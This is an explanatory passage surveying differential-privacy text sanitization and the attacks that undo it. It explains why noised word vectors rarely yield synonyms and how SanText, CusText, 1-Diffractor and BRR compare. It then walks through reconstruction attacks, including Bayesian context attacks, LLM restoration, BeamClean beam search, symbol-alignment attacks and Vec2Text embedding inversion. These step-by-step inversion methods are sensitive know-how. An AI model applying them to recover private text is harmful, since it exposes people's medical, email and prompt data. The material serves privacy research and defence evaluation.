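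Words behaved differently. Asghar and colleagues drew 5,000 random words and sorted the outputs into three groups: the original word, its 100 nearest neighbours, and everything else. At low ε nearly all outputs were distant words. As ε rose, the original took over from them directly, and the 100 nearest neighbours hardly ever appeared. With the 300-number GloVe vectors the changeover came between ε = 10 and ε = 20, and with Word2Vec, another public table, between 50 and 60. The pattern was similar in all ten tables they used:

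| Source of the vectors | Numbers per vector | Words in the table |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, trained on Twitter | 25, 50, 100 or 200 | 1,193,514 |
| GloVe, trained on Wikipedia | 50, 100, 200 or 300 | 400,000 |
| Word2Vec | 300 | 3,000,000 |
| fastText | 300 | 2,519,370 |

Feyisetan and colleagues had published a list of sample outputs that looks better than this, with "encryption" turning into "encrypted" and "decryption". The two results are compatible, because the list shows only that near-synonyms can come out, which the counts over 5,000 words show is rare.

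Asghar and colleagues explain the pattern with a map. Suppose a system hides people's home states by moving each person a random distance and then reporting the nearest state. Someone from Kansas will often land in a neighbouring state. Someone from Hawaii will land in the Pacific, where the nearest state is still Hawaii, so the report reveals their home state. Earlier researchers had noticed that isolated points get less protection but treated them as exceptions, whereas nearly every word in a table of word vectors is isolated in this way.

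### Why near-synonyms lose

A noisy point is nearer to a neighbour x than to the original word w only if the noise's projection, the part of it that points from w towards x, is more than half the distance between the two words. The nearest word is therefore still w if this projection is less than half the distance for every other word in the table.

The projection is much shorter than the noise itself, for the same reason that σ = 0.01 was so weak. The noise is about n/ε long, and the cosine of its angle with the line is typically about 1/√n, so the projection is typically about √n/ε. Asghar and colleagues prove that its standard deviation is exactly √(n + 1)/ε.

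For 300-dimensional GloVe vectors at ε = 10, the noise has a length of about 30, and a word's nearest neighbour is 5.8 away on average over the 5,000 sampled words. The noise is about five times as long as this gap, but its component along the line to the neighbour is typically only 1.7. The noisy vector ends up closer to the neighbour than to the original word only if that component points toward the neighbour and exceeds half the gap, or 2.9. This happens about 5% of the time.

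When the original word is not chosen, its nearest neighbour has little advantage over the other candidates. The same calculation applies to any two words. The projection needed for the second neighbour to be chosen over the first is only 0.28, and for the 101st it is 1.0. The typical projection is 1.7, so the noise easily outweighs both differences.

| ε | Typical projection | Chance that the nearest neighbour beats the original | Chance that it beats the 101st neighbour |
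|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 20% | 61% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 5% | 72% |
| 20 | 0.9 | under 0.1% | 88% |

The table has 400,000 words, and only 100 of them count as close to the original. Noise strong enough to displace the original word also scrambles the order of the rest, so the replacement is usually a distant word because there are so many of them. Noise weak enough to preserve that order leaves the original word in place.

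Asghar and colleagues conclude that the problem gets only slightly worse in higher dimensions. In the Twitter tables, going from 25 to 200 dimensions makes the nearest neighbour 2.5 times as distant, but it also makes the typical projection 2.8 times as long, so the two changes nearly cancel.

The formal guarantee is as loose for words as it was for sentences. When a word's nearest neighbour is 5.8 away and ε = 10, the guarantee allows the odds between the two words to shift by a factor of up to e⁵⁸. Reducing the exponent to 1 would require noise with a length of about 1,700.

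### Moving on to a neighbour of the result

Asghar and colleagues propose adding a step after the mechanism finds the word nearest to the noisy point. This step ranks that word's neighbours, counting the word itself as rank 0, and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(−cεk), where k is the rank. The constant c controls how far the choice tends to be from the nearest word.

The ranking has to start from the mechanism's output, not the original word, so that the extra step is also post-processing. A step that used the original word would leak more about it. Rank also can't simply replace distance in the definition of metric privacy, because it isn't symmetric. For example, word A can be word B's second-nearest neighbour while B is A's fourth-nearest.

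For the 300-number GloVe vectors, they chose c = 0.04 by trial and error. At ε = 10, the extra step then keeps the word it is given 33% of the time, moves to the first neighbour 22% of the time and to the second 15%. In their plots, over the range of ε where close neighbours had been almost absent, the outputs are now split much more evenly among the original word, its close neighbours and distant words. However, c has to be tuned separately for each table, and Word2Vec needed 0.007.

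The improvement probably comes almost entirely from words that the noise had left unchanged, two-thirds of which now become near-synonyms. If the noise has already changed "weekly" to "quiz", the extra step picks a neighbour of "quiz". The step should therefore make the output harder to trace back, but it can't remove the unrelated words.

### Changing the noise or the choice

Other researchers have changed the mechanism itself to fix different weaknesses. Xu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric*, focused on the most isolated words. In a set of 7,613 tweets, the most isolated word was 35 times as far from its nearest neighbour as the least isolated word was from its own. The 50 most isolated words were also rare, appearing on average in about 0.1% of tweets, so a word that the noise leaves unchanged may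 point to a particular tweet.

To fix this, they stretch the noise in the directions where word vectors vary most and shrink it in the others, keeping its overall scale the same. This makes the noise more likely to move an isolated word closer to another word. They tested each of 28,596 words 100 times, using 300-dimensional GloVe vectors at ε = 10. On average, a word stayed the same in 65 runs with ordinary Laplace noise and in 25 with the stretched noise. Classifiers for disaster tweets and spam messages did about equally well with either kind of noise.

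The stretched noise satisfies metric privacy for a stretched distance, called the Mahalanobis distance. The same ε therefore does not give the same protection as it does with ordinary Laplace noise, which is also true of the rescaled distance of Tsai and colleagues. Asghar and colleagues expect the all-or-nothing pattern to persist because the method still ends with a search for the nearest word.

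Carvalho and colleagues dropped that search. Their truncated exponential mechanism, TEM, scores every word within a cut-off distance γ as minus its distance from the original, adds random noise to the scores and outputs the word with the highest noisy score. One extra entry stands for all the words beyond γ, and if it scores highest, the mechanism picks one of them at random. TEM adapts to the words nearby, whereas Laplace noise has the same scale in crowded and empty parts of the space. TEM also works with any distance metric, and the word vectors may come from private text.

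TEM, which scored 75% against 52% on film reviews at ε = 2, may give very little protection at larger ε. Carvalho and colleagues set the cut-off γ by a formula that keeps the output within it 99.9% of the time. For a table of 400,000 words and ε = 10, the formula gives γ ≈ 4.0. In the 300-number GloVe table, the average distance from a word to its nearest neighbour is 5.8. A word with its nearest neighbour that far away has no other word within the cut-off, so TEM returns it unchanged 999 times in 1,000. Carvalho and colleagues say that the formal protection is not significant from ε = 4 upwards.

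SanText, which Yue and colleagues published in 2021, also chooses a word directly. It calculates in advance the probability that each word replaces each other word, which avoids a search for every word. The probability is proportional to e^(−ε·d/2). Asghar and colleagues tested this rule on their GloVe and Word2Vec tables and found that it still almost never chose close neighbours. At ε = 5, a neighbour 5.8 away has about one two-millionth of the original word's weight. Even if all 400,000 words were that close, their combined weight would be only a fifth of the original's, so the rule would choose the original at least 83% of the time.

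CusText (Chen et al., 2023) gives each word a short list of similar words and draws the replacement from that list. This prevents unrelated replacements, but each replacement shows which list the original word belonged to, so the method can hide a word only among others that share its list.

Meisenbacher and colleagues wanted to reduce both the noise and the computation. Their method, 1-Diffractor, arranges the whole vocabulary in a line by starting with a random word and repeatedly adding the nearest remaining neighbour of the last word. To replace a word, it adds a random integer to the word's position and outputs the word at the new position. At ε = 1, the position stays the same 46% of the time and moves by one place in either direction 34% of the time. The method can also use several lines built from different word-vector tables and choose at random among the results.

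This comes close to solving the open problem, described by Asghar and colleagues, of finding a true distance metric under which a word is no farther from its nearest neighbour than that neighbour is from the next one. Positions in a line have this property. But a word has only two places beside it, so some of its synonyms must end up far along the line, and the guarantee then does almost nothing to make the two words hard to tell apart. Words near the end of the line have few good neighbours, because most have already been placed elsewhere.

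On a dataset of film-review sentences, 1-Diffractor altered text more than 90 times as fast as earlier methods. An estimate extrapolated from 1,000 random words gave a speed-up of more than 15 times. It also keeps more of the meaning at a given ε, but its ε is based on how many places apart words are in a list, so this comparison is not very informative. Classifier scores on the altered text are a fairer guide. At ε = 1, a classifier of film-review sentiment scored 83%, against 90% on the original text, and a classifier that guessed the gender of people reviewing companies scored 71%, against 74%. At ε = 0.1, the scores were 69% for sentiment and 64% for gender, so in these tests the noise that hid the writers' gender also removed much of the sentiment.

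The remaining obstacle is storage, because altering words before they leave a phone requires keeping the whole table of word vectors on it, which can take up several gigabytes. *BRR* (Carvalho, Vasiloudis and Feyisetan, 2021) converts each vector to 256 bits and flips each bit at random with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). In earlier work, such conversions shrank a table by 97% and reduced accuracy by about 2%. To compare *BRR* with Feyisetan's method, which uses a different distance, the paper multiplied each ε by the average distance between words and matched the products. Matched this way, film-review classifiers did about equally well with both methods below ε = 5, and better with *BRR* above it. The comparison is approximate, because a privacy guarantee depends on particular pairs of words rather than the average.

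### Length and grammar

Replacing words one at a time has faults that no choice of noise can remove. In *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022), Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum object that the output always has as many words as the input, a leak already mentioned. Length alone can be revealing. If a form asks for a patient's current medicines, a one-word answer probably means "none" and a twelve-word answer does not, whatever the replacement words are. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover this because it applies only to comparisons between texts of the same length.

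They also object that the method introduces grammatical errors, because it processes each word without considering its neighbours and the vectors group words by topic more than by grammatical role. *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024) includes a text processed by Feyisetan's method, with 300-dimensional vectors and ε = 5, that begins "relay neighborhood crime dubai hiroshima vampyre".

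That output is typical in being almost all nouns. In *Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax*, Arnold, Yesilbas and Weinzierl (2023) ran 24,525 words through the mechanism 100 times each and found that the replacements drifted towards nouns as they added more noise. Mattern and his co-authors had estimated that 7.8% of words change their grammatical category. Arnold and colleagues found far more changes at the same ε, partly because they distinguished eleven categories instead of four.

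To fix this, they take the 20 words nearest to the noisy point and choose the closest one that has the same category as the original. In one of their examples, the plain mechanism replaced "before" with "1979", while the new one replaced it with "since". At ε = 10, the share of words that kept their category rose from about half to 81.4%. The starting figure is unclear because the paper gives 45.1% in one place as the share that changed category and in another as the share that kept it. Performance on later tasks improved by up to 4.66%.

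Arnold and colleagues describe the privacy as comparable, but this remedy uses the original word after adding the noise, which Asghar and colleagues were careful to avoid. The bound still holds for two original words of the same category, because the same rule turns the noisy point into a word, but it no longer follows for a noun and a verb, whose rules differ. An observer who sees a verb in the output can infer that the original was probably a verb, and at low ε this may reveal more than the noise alone would have.

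*A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024) works with collocations, groups of words that often occur together. A phrase such as "San Francisco" can receive one vector and one replacement, which avoids hybrids like "st. antonio". The replacement may also have a different number of words, so the length of the new text no longer always matches that of the original. The tests mostly used Feyisetan's mechanism, with a single statistic to identify collocations.

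Instead of replacing individual words, some researchers use a language model to rewrite the sentence, adding randomness as the model chooses each next word. These methods can produce grammatical sentences of any length. Meisenbacher and colleagues object that the models take a lot of computing power to run, and that methods that add noise to a model's internal vectors, such as DP-BART, need very large values of ε.

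## Recovering the original words with the help of context

Methods that replace words one at a time ignore the rest of the sentence when choosing each replacement, but an attacker can use the whole sentence to guess the original words. For example, the altered clinic note contains "undergone quiz therapy approaches", and a reader can guess that "approaches" replaced "sessions" because therapy usually comes in sessions. Language models can make guesses like this for thousands of documents. In several experiments, they have recovered far more text than the simpler attacks that defenders had used to test their noise.

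### Weighing the noise against the language

Let y be what the attacker holds, either altered words or noisy vectors, and let w be any text that might have produced it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of w given y is proportional to

P(y | w) × P(w).

The first factor is the chance that the noise would turn w into y. Anyone who knows the method and its ε can calculate it, and defenders often publish both because the guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy. The second factor is the chance that someone would write w, which a language model can estimate. The attacker's best guess is the text for which the product of the two factors is largest. If the defender adds noise to each word separately, the first factor is a product of one term per word, but the second factor can't be split this way because the words of a sentence depend on each other.

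Suppose a nurse writes "For her diabetes she injects insulin before every meal", and a privacy filter can change only the disease and the drug. The filter has lists of 20 diseases and 20 drugs. It keeps each word 24% of the time and replaces it with each of the other 19 words on its list 4% of the time. It releases "For her arthritis she injects morphine before every meal". The table compares four of the 400 possible originals. The figures in the third column are invented, but they are the kind a language model would supply.

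| Possible original | Chance that the filter releases "arthritis" and "morphine" | Relative frequency of this sentence in ordinary writing | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes, insulin | 0.0016 | 1,000 | 1.60 | 77% |
| arthritis, morphine | 0.0576 | 5 | 0.29 | 14% |
| arthritis, insulin | 0.0096 | 20 | 0.19 | 9% |
| diabetes, morphine | 0.0096 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5% |

Without context, each released word is six times as likely to be the original as any other word on its list. An attacker who ignores the rest of the sentence therefore guesses arthritis and morphine, which are both wrong. But people who inject something before every meal are nearly always taking insulin for diabetes, so an attacker who uses the context recovers both original words.

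The filter has met its guarantee of local differential privacy with ε ≈ 1.8 among the words on a list, so the two released words can shift the odds by a factor of at most 36. The rest of the sentence favoured diabetes and insulin over arthritis and morphine by 200 to 1, and the release cut this to about 5.6 to 1. This was the largest reduction that ε allowed, but the unaltered words still made diabetes and insulin the more likely pair. The filter could also alter "injects" and "meal", which would weaken the context but make the text less useful.

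### How many words an ideal attacker recovers

In *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked out the best possible attack of this kind on SanText+ and CusText+. These are versions of SanText and CusText that alter only the words they treat as sensitive.

The context-free attack handles one altered word at a time. For each output word y, it picks the original word x with the largest P(y | x) × P(x), where P(x) is how often the word occurs. No other strategy that uses only y can do better, because sometimes picking another candidate gives a success rate that is an average of the candidates' probabilities, which can't exceed the largest of them. The contextual attack also multiplies by the probability of the rest of the altered sentence given x and y.

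To find the upper limit for each attack, Tong and colleagues gave the attacker the true word frequencies of the private sentences, which a real attacker would not have. The limit is exact for the context-free attack but estimated for the contextual one, because nobody can calculate the probability of every possible altered sentence. They made the estimate with BERT, a 2018 language model, which they trained on the original and altered sentences to judge whether a candidate word fits. They describe the exact limit for the contextual attack as an open question, so an attacker with a better language model might exceed their estimate.

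The practical versions of the attacks need only the method's probabilities and a sample of similar text, called a shadow dataset. Tong and colleagues used 1,000 sentences separate from the private ones and made 100 altered copies of each to train BERT. BERT receives the altered sentence once with the released word and once with a candidate in its place, and learns to tell whether the candidate is the original. The attack adds a small constant to every word frequency so it can rank words that never occur in the sample. Without this constant, the context-free attack on film reviews protected by SanText+ at ε = 3.2 recovered 68% of the words instead of 84%.

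They used four datasets: film reviews (SST-2), questions paired with passages that may answer them (QNLI), news articles (AG News) and reviews of businesses (Yelp). They compared seven attacks, counting the two upper limits as attacks. The three earlier ones each ignore something useful:

- Embedding inversion picks the word whose vector is nearest to that of the released word, so it ignores both word frequency and context.
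- Inversion BERT trains a model to map altered words back to originals one at a time.
- Mask token inference hides each released word and asks BERT to fill the gap, which throws away the evidence in the released word itself.

On SST-2 with CusText+ at ε = 4, the contextual attack recovered 50.3% of the sensitive words, close to the estimated limit of 52.5%. Tong and colleagues report this as a 46.4% improvement over Inversion BERT, the best earlier attack. This appears to be a relative gain, which would mean that Inversion BERT recovered about 34%.

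Context accounts for only a small part of that gain, which came mostly from using the method's probabilities and the frequencies of words. When Tong and colleagues restricted the contextual attack to the single most likely candidate from the context-free attack, so context could not affect the result, it still recovered 47.0%. Context matters more when the noise is stronger and each released word reveals less about the original. With SanText+ at ε = 2 on the same reviews, the limit with context was 30.1% higher than the limit without it, which would raise recovery from about 18% to about 23%.

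Recovery also rises very steeply with ε. The context-free attack recovered these shares of words from SanText+:

| Dataset | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.8 | ε = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 18.0% | 65.0% | 84.3% |
| QNLI | 15.5% | 71.1% | 86.5% |
| AG News | 22.3% | 71.2% | 89.4% |

Many of the words recovered at higher values of ε are probably words that SanText+ had left unchanged, because the probability of keeping the original word grows quickly with ε. Tong and colleagues observe that at large ε their attacks and embedding inversion usually pick the same word. At small ε, a defender who tested with only one of the earlier attacks could easily have concluded that the text was safe, and which attack looks weakest depends on the setting. On AG News at ε = 1, embedding inversion recovered less than 9% of the words, about a third as many as Inversion BERT. On QNLI at ε = 3.2, Inversion BERT and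 mask token inference recovered less than half as many words as the others.

The attack needs little compute. On one graphics card, the context-free version handles 1,000 words in under 5 minutes and the contextual version in under 25. It also works with little data, since a shadow dataset of 200 sentences still gave 47.3%. However, the shadow dataset has to resemble the target. When Tong and colleagues prepared the attack on film reviews and used it on QNLI, it lost most of its advantage over the earlier attacks.

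### Asking a language model to restore the text

Meisenbacher and three co-authors extended this work in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*. They objected that Tong and colleagues had tested only methods that choose replacements directly, not methods that add noise to vectors. They also thought BERT was a poor substitute for the chatbots that attackers can now use.

Their other objection concerned text length. Tong and colleagues gave every word the same ε. By composition, at ε = 1 per word, a 50-word review has a total ε of 50 and a 400-word review has a total of 400, so an average over both mixes two very different guarantees. Meisenbacher and his co-authors instead gave every text in a dataset the same total, calculated by multiplying a base ε by the average number of words per text, and divided it equally among each text's words. The Yelp reviews average 209 words,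 so at a base of 1 every review gets a total of 208. Each word then gets 4.2 in a 50-word review and 0.52 in a 400-word review.

Equal totals make the comparison fair but don't make the texts safe. If every word of two reviews lies one unit apart, a total of 208 still allows the odds between them to shift by a factor of e²⁰⁸. Short texts also get much less noise than before. When Meisenbacher and his co-authors ran SanText+ on emails both ways, equal totals preserved more meaning but made the writers slightly easier to identify.

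*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) applies a similar correction to methods that rewrite whole sentences. DP-BART's ε covers the full sentence, while the ε for DP-Prompt and DP-MLM covers a single token. The paper measures how much each method leaks to a language-model attack, and converting all the ε values to sentence level did not change the ranking.

The Munich experiments tested SanText+, Feyisetan's mechanism, a version of that mechanism with stretched noise, and 1-Diffractor. The texts were 17,295 Yelp reviews by ten people, 709 posts by 50 people on a mental health forum, and 12,283 emails by 28 Enron employees. The attacker knows the method and the ε, and has three texts similar to the target. The attacker alters them with the same method, shows a language model the original and altered versions, and asks it to restore the target text without changing its length. Most tests used GPT-4o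 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did about as well on some measures.

These experiments measured how close the restored text was to the original in meaning, how fluent it was, and how often a classifier could identify the author. They did not count recovered words. One classifier was trained on unaltered texts and the other on altered ones. The table shows how often each identified the right author before and after GPT-4o mini restored the text. On the original texts, accuracy was 95.0% for Yelp and 38.0% for Enron.

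| Texts and method | Classifier trained on ordinary text: before → after | Classifier trained on altered text: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, Feyisetan's mechanism, ε = 1 | 20.2% → 11.3% | 73.5% → 25.6% |
| Yelp, Feyisetan's mechanism, ε = 20 | 55.9% → 52.5% | 84.0% → 76.5% |
| Yelp, 1-Diffractor, ε = 0.1 | 46.9% → 59.1% | 88.4% → 80.8% |
| Enron, Feyisetan's mechanism, ε = 1 | 7.0% → 9.9% | 20.9% → 12.7% |
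| Enron, Feyisetan's mechanism, ε = 20 | 14.7% → 29.5% | 33.3% → 31.2% |

Restoring the emails doubled the first classifier's success at ε = 20, presumably because it had been trained on normal English and handled the restored text better than the garbled text. The second classifier had already learned to identify authors from traces in garbled text, and the language model removed some of those traces. GPT-4o mini made the texts closer in meaning to the originals in nearly every test, and much more fluent, but it also replaced the author's style with its own and added invented details.

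For example, the writer of one Enron email had talked to Karen about a weekend in Bolinas, a small Californian town, and about dinner with David and Nina. At ε = 20, Feyisetan's mechanism left all four names in place. GPT-4o mini kept them and turned the garbled rest into a fluent message about a birthday gift, Flag Day and a trip to the mountains, none of which was in the original. At ε = 1, almost nothing survived the noise, and the model wrote about Collingwood fans and a prosciutto party. "Bolinas" did survive, probably because such a rare word has no close neighbours.

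When the noise is strong, the model builds on the wrong words and moves the text further from its author, but weak noise leaves enough correct clues for it to restore part of the meaning. The model also changes the length of the text despite its instructions, which hides the original length that word-by-word replacement always reveals.

This kind of attack may still be harmful, because an attacker who holds the altered text still has it after the language model has rewritten it, and can use whichever version works better. Restoration improves privacy only if the defender does it and releases only the restored text. Meisenbacher and his co-authors recommend that defenders add strong noise, try several language models, and publish the output of the one that best balances privacy and usefulness. Since the model receives only the altered text, this step is post-processing and the privacy guarantee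 still holds.

Restoration sometimes makes the text much less useful. A classifier that sorted the mental health posts by condition scored 71.8% on the originals, 63.4% after Feyisetan's mechanism at ε = 1, and 53.5% after GPT-4o mini had restored the noised posts. These posts can't show whether authors stay hidden, because even on the originals the classifier did no better than always naming the most frequent author. The Yelp and Enron texts are public, so the language models may have seen them in training, which would make restoration easier than with private text.

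Attackers who can run the noise method can make as many pairs of original and altered texts as they want and train a model on them. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) describes such an attack, in which GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, learns to rebuild users' prompts from text altered by Feyisetan's mechanism.

Some defences have a language model on the user's own machine rewrite the text instead of adding noise. In *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search*, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) have the model delete or generalise each private detail, try several versions and keep the best. They report that attacks modelled on those of Tong and colleagues recovered only 3.07% of the changed words. This is weak evidence of protection, because the attacks rely on knowing how likely the method is to replace one word with another, and those probabilities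 aren't available when a model rewrites freely. The attack that used context did no better than the one that didn't. The rewriting also made the text less useful. A classifier that predicted the outcome of court cases was right 82% of the time on the original documents and 48% of the time on fully rewritten ones.

### Noisy vectors sent to a hosted model

Noisy token vectors give the operator of a hosted model more information than altered words do, because the nearest word only roughly indicates where a noisy vector lies. The simplest attack discards this extra information by matching each vector to the nearest token in the embedding table. Defenders have often used that attack to show that their noise works. Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues at Protopia AI cite Split-and-Denoise as an example.

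Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025), in *BeamClean*, replaced nearest-vector matching with the full Bayesian rule. Their attacker has the noisy vectors and the model's embedding table, but knows neither the language model nor the amount of noise. The attack reads the vectors from left to right:

1. It starts with an empty text and a rough guess at the strength of the noise.
2. At each new vector, it adjusts this guess to the value that best explains the vector, given the candidate texts so far and the tokens that a language model expects next.
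3. It extends every candidate text by every token in the table. It multiplies each candidate's score by the probability of the noisy vector given the new token, and by the language model's probability for that token.
4. It keeps the candidates with the highest scores, 20 in the main test, and moves to the next vector.

The attack keeps 20 candidates, a method called beam search, so it can revise an early word when later ones make another choice more likely. Its estimate of the noise improves as it proceeds, because the same noise applies to the whole text.

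A rough calculation shows why the language model helps so much. Suppose that all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.2's table are equally far apart, and that σ is 0.4 times the distance between them. Any one wrong token is then unlikely to be closer to the noisy vector than the right one, but with so many wrong tokens, at least one nearly always is. Nearest-vector matching would be right about once in 200 tries. If the preceding words leave only 20 plausible tokens, matching among those 20 would be right about half the time.

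Kale and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model, as the language prior. They tested the attack mainly on MRPC, a benchmark of sentence pairs, and took the prompts with personal details from PAPILLON, another benchmark.

| Vectors and noise | ε | Recovered by BeamClean | Recovered by nearest-vector matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 token vectors, Laplace | 8.5 | 86% of tokens | 18% |
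| Llama 3.2 token vectors, Gaussian | 15 | 74.3% of tokens | 42.1% |
| GPT-2 token vectors, Laplace | 9.6 | 77% of tokens | 17% |
| Prompts with personal details, Laplace | 8.5 | 60% of the details | 1.9% |

A company that tested its protection only with nearest-vector matching would have concluded that 98% of the personal details were hidden, although an attacker with a small language model could recover most of them. The third row shows that the attacker doesn't need the same model as the victim, but Kale and colleagues made this test easier by limiting the vocabulary to tokens that occur in the benchmark. They calculate ε by the ordinary definition, from the largest change in the vector, so their values can't be compared with the ε = 10 of the clinic note.

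BeamClean has practical limits. An early mistake can lead to more, because the language model then predicts from the wrong words. The computation required grows with the number of candidates and the length of the text, and the researchers cut the texts in one of their datasets to 32 tokens. They tested only noise that does not depend on the input. Their results are strong evidence against such noise at the levels tested, but they are not evidence that learned noise would do better. The abstract nevertheless concludes that the results show the need for learned noise that depends on the input, and Protopia AI has a commercial interest in such protection. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026) describes one learned method, SGT, which trains a model to turn the user's vectors into noisy ones, but it also warns that inversion attacks remain a critical threat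 to methods that send transformed vectors.

Newer defences do not always account for BeamClean. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) proposes randomly rounding the coordinates of token vectors to a few levels. It measures privacy by the success rate of an embedding inversion attack, and at equal measured privacy, the rounding preserves the quality of the model's text better than Gaussian noise. If that attack treats each vector separately, as such attacks usually do, two methods with equal scores might differ greatly in how well they resist BeamClean.

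Running the first layers of the model on the user's machine changes what the operator sees, but tests of this setup have the same weakness. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, a decoder recovered about 59% of tokens when two layers ran locally, 44% with four and 35% with eight. It guessed each token separately, and the paper calls these figures a lower bound because an attacker with a language model could do better.

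Predictable text seems much easier to recover. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), an attack on the output of GPT-2's first six layers, with no noise added, recovered every token of a set of templated clinical notes, 65% of the tokens in computer code and 63% in Wikipedia text. In a separate test on short passages, at least 77% of tokens were recoverable without a defence, and Gaussian noise with σ = 15 reduced this to between 10% and 55%. The σ is so large because the numbers inside a model are on a different scale from those in a sentence embedding. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) found random noise largely ineffective against its own attack on the same kind of system. It proposes noise calculated to maximise the attacker's error, which is promising but needs testing against attackers who know about it.

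### Scrambling without noise

Other designs apply a secret but fixed transformation to the token vectors, so a given token always becomes the same scrambled vector. The hosted model can be adapted to read these vectors with almost no loss of quality, which isn't possible with random noise. These designs offer no privacy guarantee, and attacks on them have been effective. In *An Inversion Attack Against Obfuscated Embedding Matrix in Language Model Inference*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recovered 100% of the text protected by one such scheme, which moved and reflected the vectors.

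Later schemes disrupt the distances between vectors more thoroughly, but an attacker can still recover the words from context. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Semantic Manifold Alignment Attack*, treat the scrambled vectors as words in an unknown language. Their attacker ignores the numbers in the vectors and looks only at which vectors occur near each other in the text. The attacker uses these patterns to build a new set of word vectors for the unknown language, and does the same for public text split into the same kinds of tokens. In both sets, "doctor" will be near "hospital", whatever symbols stand for the two words. The attack matches the most frequent symbols first, by comparing the distances among them, and then extends the match to the whole vocabulary.

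Li and colleagues report scores above 80 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the rebuilt and original texts share in order. The attacker needs a large amount of the victim's traffic to learn how the symbols are used, and also needs to know how the model splits text into tokens. The attack doesn't apply directly to fresh random noise, because the same token then becomes a different vector each time and the attacker has no stable symbols to count.

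### Names, numbers and stronger models

A language model can fill in "sessions" after "therapy", but it cannot guess the surname of a patient it knows nothing about. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses this difference as a defence. The user's machine adds noise to the letters of each word, and a hosted language model then restores the text from context. In tests on medical records and Enron emails with ε between 4 and 10, the models restored ordinary words noticeably more often than sensitive ones, which they recovered at close to the rate the paper's theory predicts.

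An inexact reconstruction can still help identify someone. The models sometimes restored "Stevenson" as "Stephenson", which is scored as a failure but would be close enough to find the person in a list of patients. Context may also reveal a name indirectly if the text mentions a public event or an unusual job.

The language models in all these experiments are weak by the standards of late 2026. Tong and colleagues used BERT, Kale and colleagues used a model with about a billion parameters, and Meisenbacher and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are far more capable, and attackers could use them in place of GPT-4o mini without changing the method. BeamClean is harder to upgrade because it needs a probability for every possible next token, which open models provide but hosted ones usually don't. The attacker would probably use a strong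 open model and pay for the extra computing.

Better models should recover more of the ordinary wording and make better use of indirect clues, but they can't improve the starting odds on a truly random secret. If a message contains a random seven-digit number, any language model starts with a one in ten million chance of guessing it, and the noisy data must raise the odds by a factor of about e¹⁶ for the attacker to be reasonably sure of it. If each digit has its own vector, that is a factor of only about e²·³ per digit, and a guarantee of ε = 8.5 per token allows much more than that.

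## Reconstructing text from sentence embeddings without noise

An attacker who steals a noise-free sentence embedding can check any guess at the text by embedding the guess and comparing the two embeddings. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴⁴ strings of 32 tokens, far too many to try. Researchers have found several ways to narrow the search, and the newer ones mostly require much less preparation.

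### Lists of words, then sentences

The attacks of 2020 recovered some of a text's words but not their order. Tsai and colleagues cite one that identified keywords after training on labelled texts from another source. Song and Raghunathan trained a model to predict which words a text contains from its embedding. Morris and colleagues later tried this method on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open model for search. It found roughly half the words (F1 of 0.51), but they were in no useful order, so its BLEU was only 0.003.

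Haoran Li, Mingshi Xu and Yangqiu Song published GEIA, the generative embedding inversion attack, in 2023. They put a sentence's embedding in the position of the first word and trained a language model to generate the original sentence from there. According to *ctELM* (2026), a paper on embeddings of clinical trials, the model starts from random weights and produces one token at a time. Raelijohn and colleagues explain that it always has the correct preceding words during training. Those words aren't available during an attack, so the model relies on its own earlier predictions, and one wrong word can cause errors in the rest of the sentence.

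GEIA requires about 100,000 pairs of texts and vectors, and the texts should resemble the victim's. On the Wikipedia passages, it scored an F1 of 0.47 and a BLEU of 0.01. It typically produces a fluent sentence on a similar subject, which may expose a diagnosis but seldom reproduces the victim's wording.

### Guessing, comparing and correcting

Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues published later in 2023, doesn't have to get the text right the first time. It uses two models of about 235 million parameters each, one to make a first guess and one to correct it:

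1. A small network converts the stolen vector into 16 artificial tokens, and the first model uses them to write a guess.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the victim's embedding model and gets its vector back.
3. The correcting model receives the stolen vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It writes a new version.
4. The attacker embeds the new version and keeps it only if it is closer to the stolen vector.
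5. The attacker repeats the correction up to 50 times. In the strongest version of the attack, eight candidate texts stay in play at once.

The reconstructed biography of the painter with the wrong birthday and birthplace came from the second of four rounds. The first guess had his name and country right but called him only an artist, and its cosine similarity was 0.85. The third round fixed everything except a missing comma, which the fourth restored.

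On the Wikipedia passages, the attack's first guess had a BLEU of 0.32 and never matched the original exactly. After 50 rounds, the attack recovered 41% of the passages exactly with one candidate and 92% with eight. The 92% figure, which made the attack famous, is for passages cut to 32 tokens from the same collection that Morris and colleagues had used for training.

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the guess's vector with the target vector. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that never received the vector of its own guess, it recovered 4.2% of the texts exactly after 50 rounds, against 52.0% for the normal corrector. The first guess matters little. The attack recovered 50.0% of texts in 20 rounds when it started from random tokens, and 51.6% when it started from a proper first guess.

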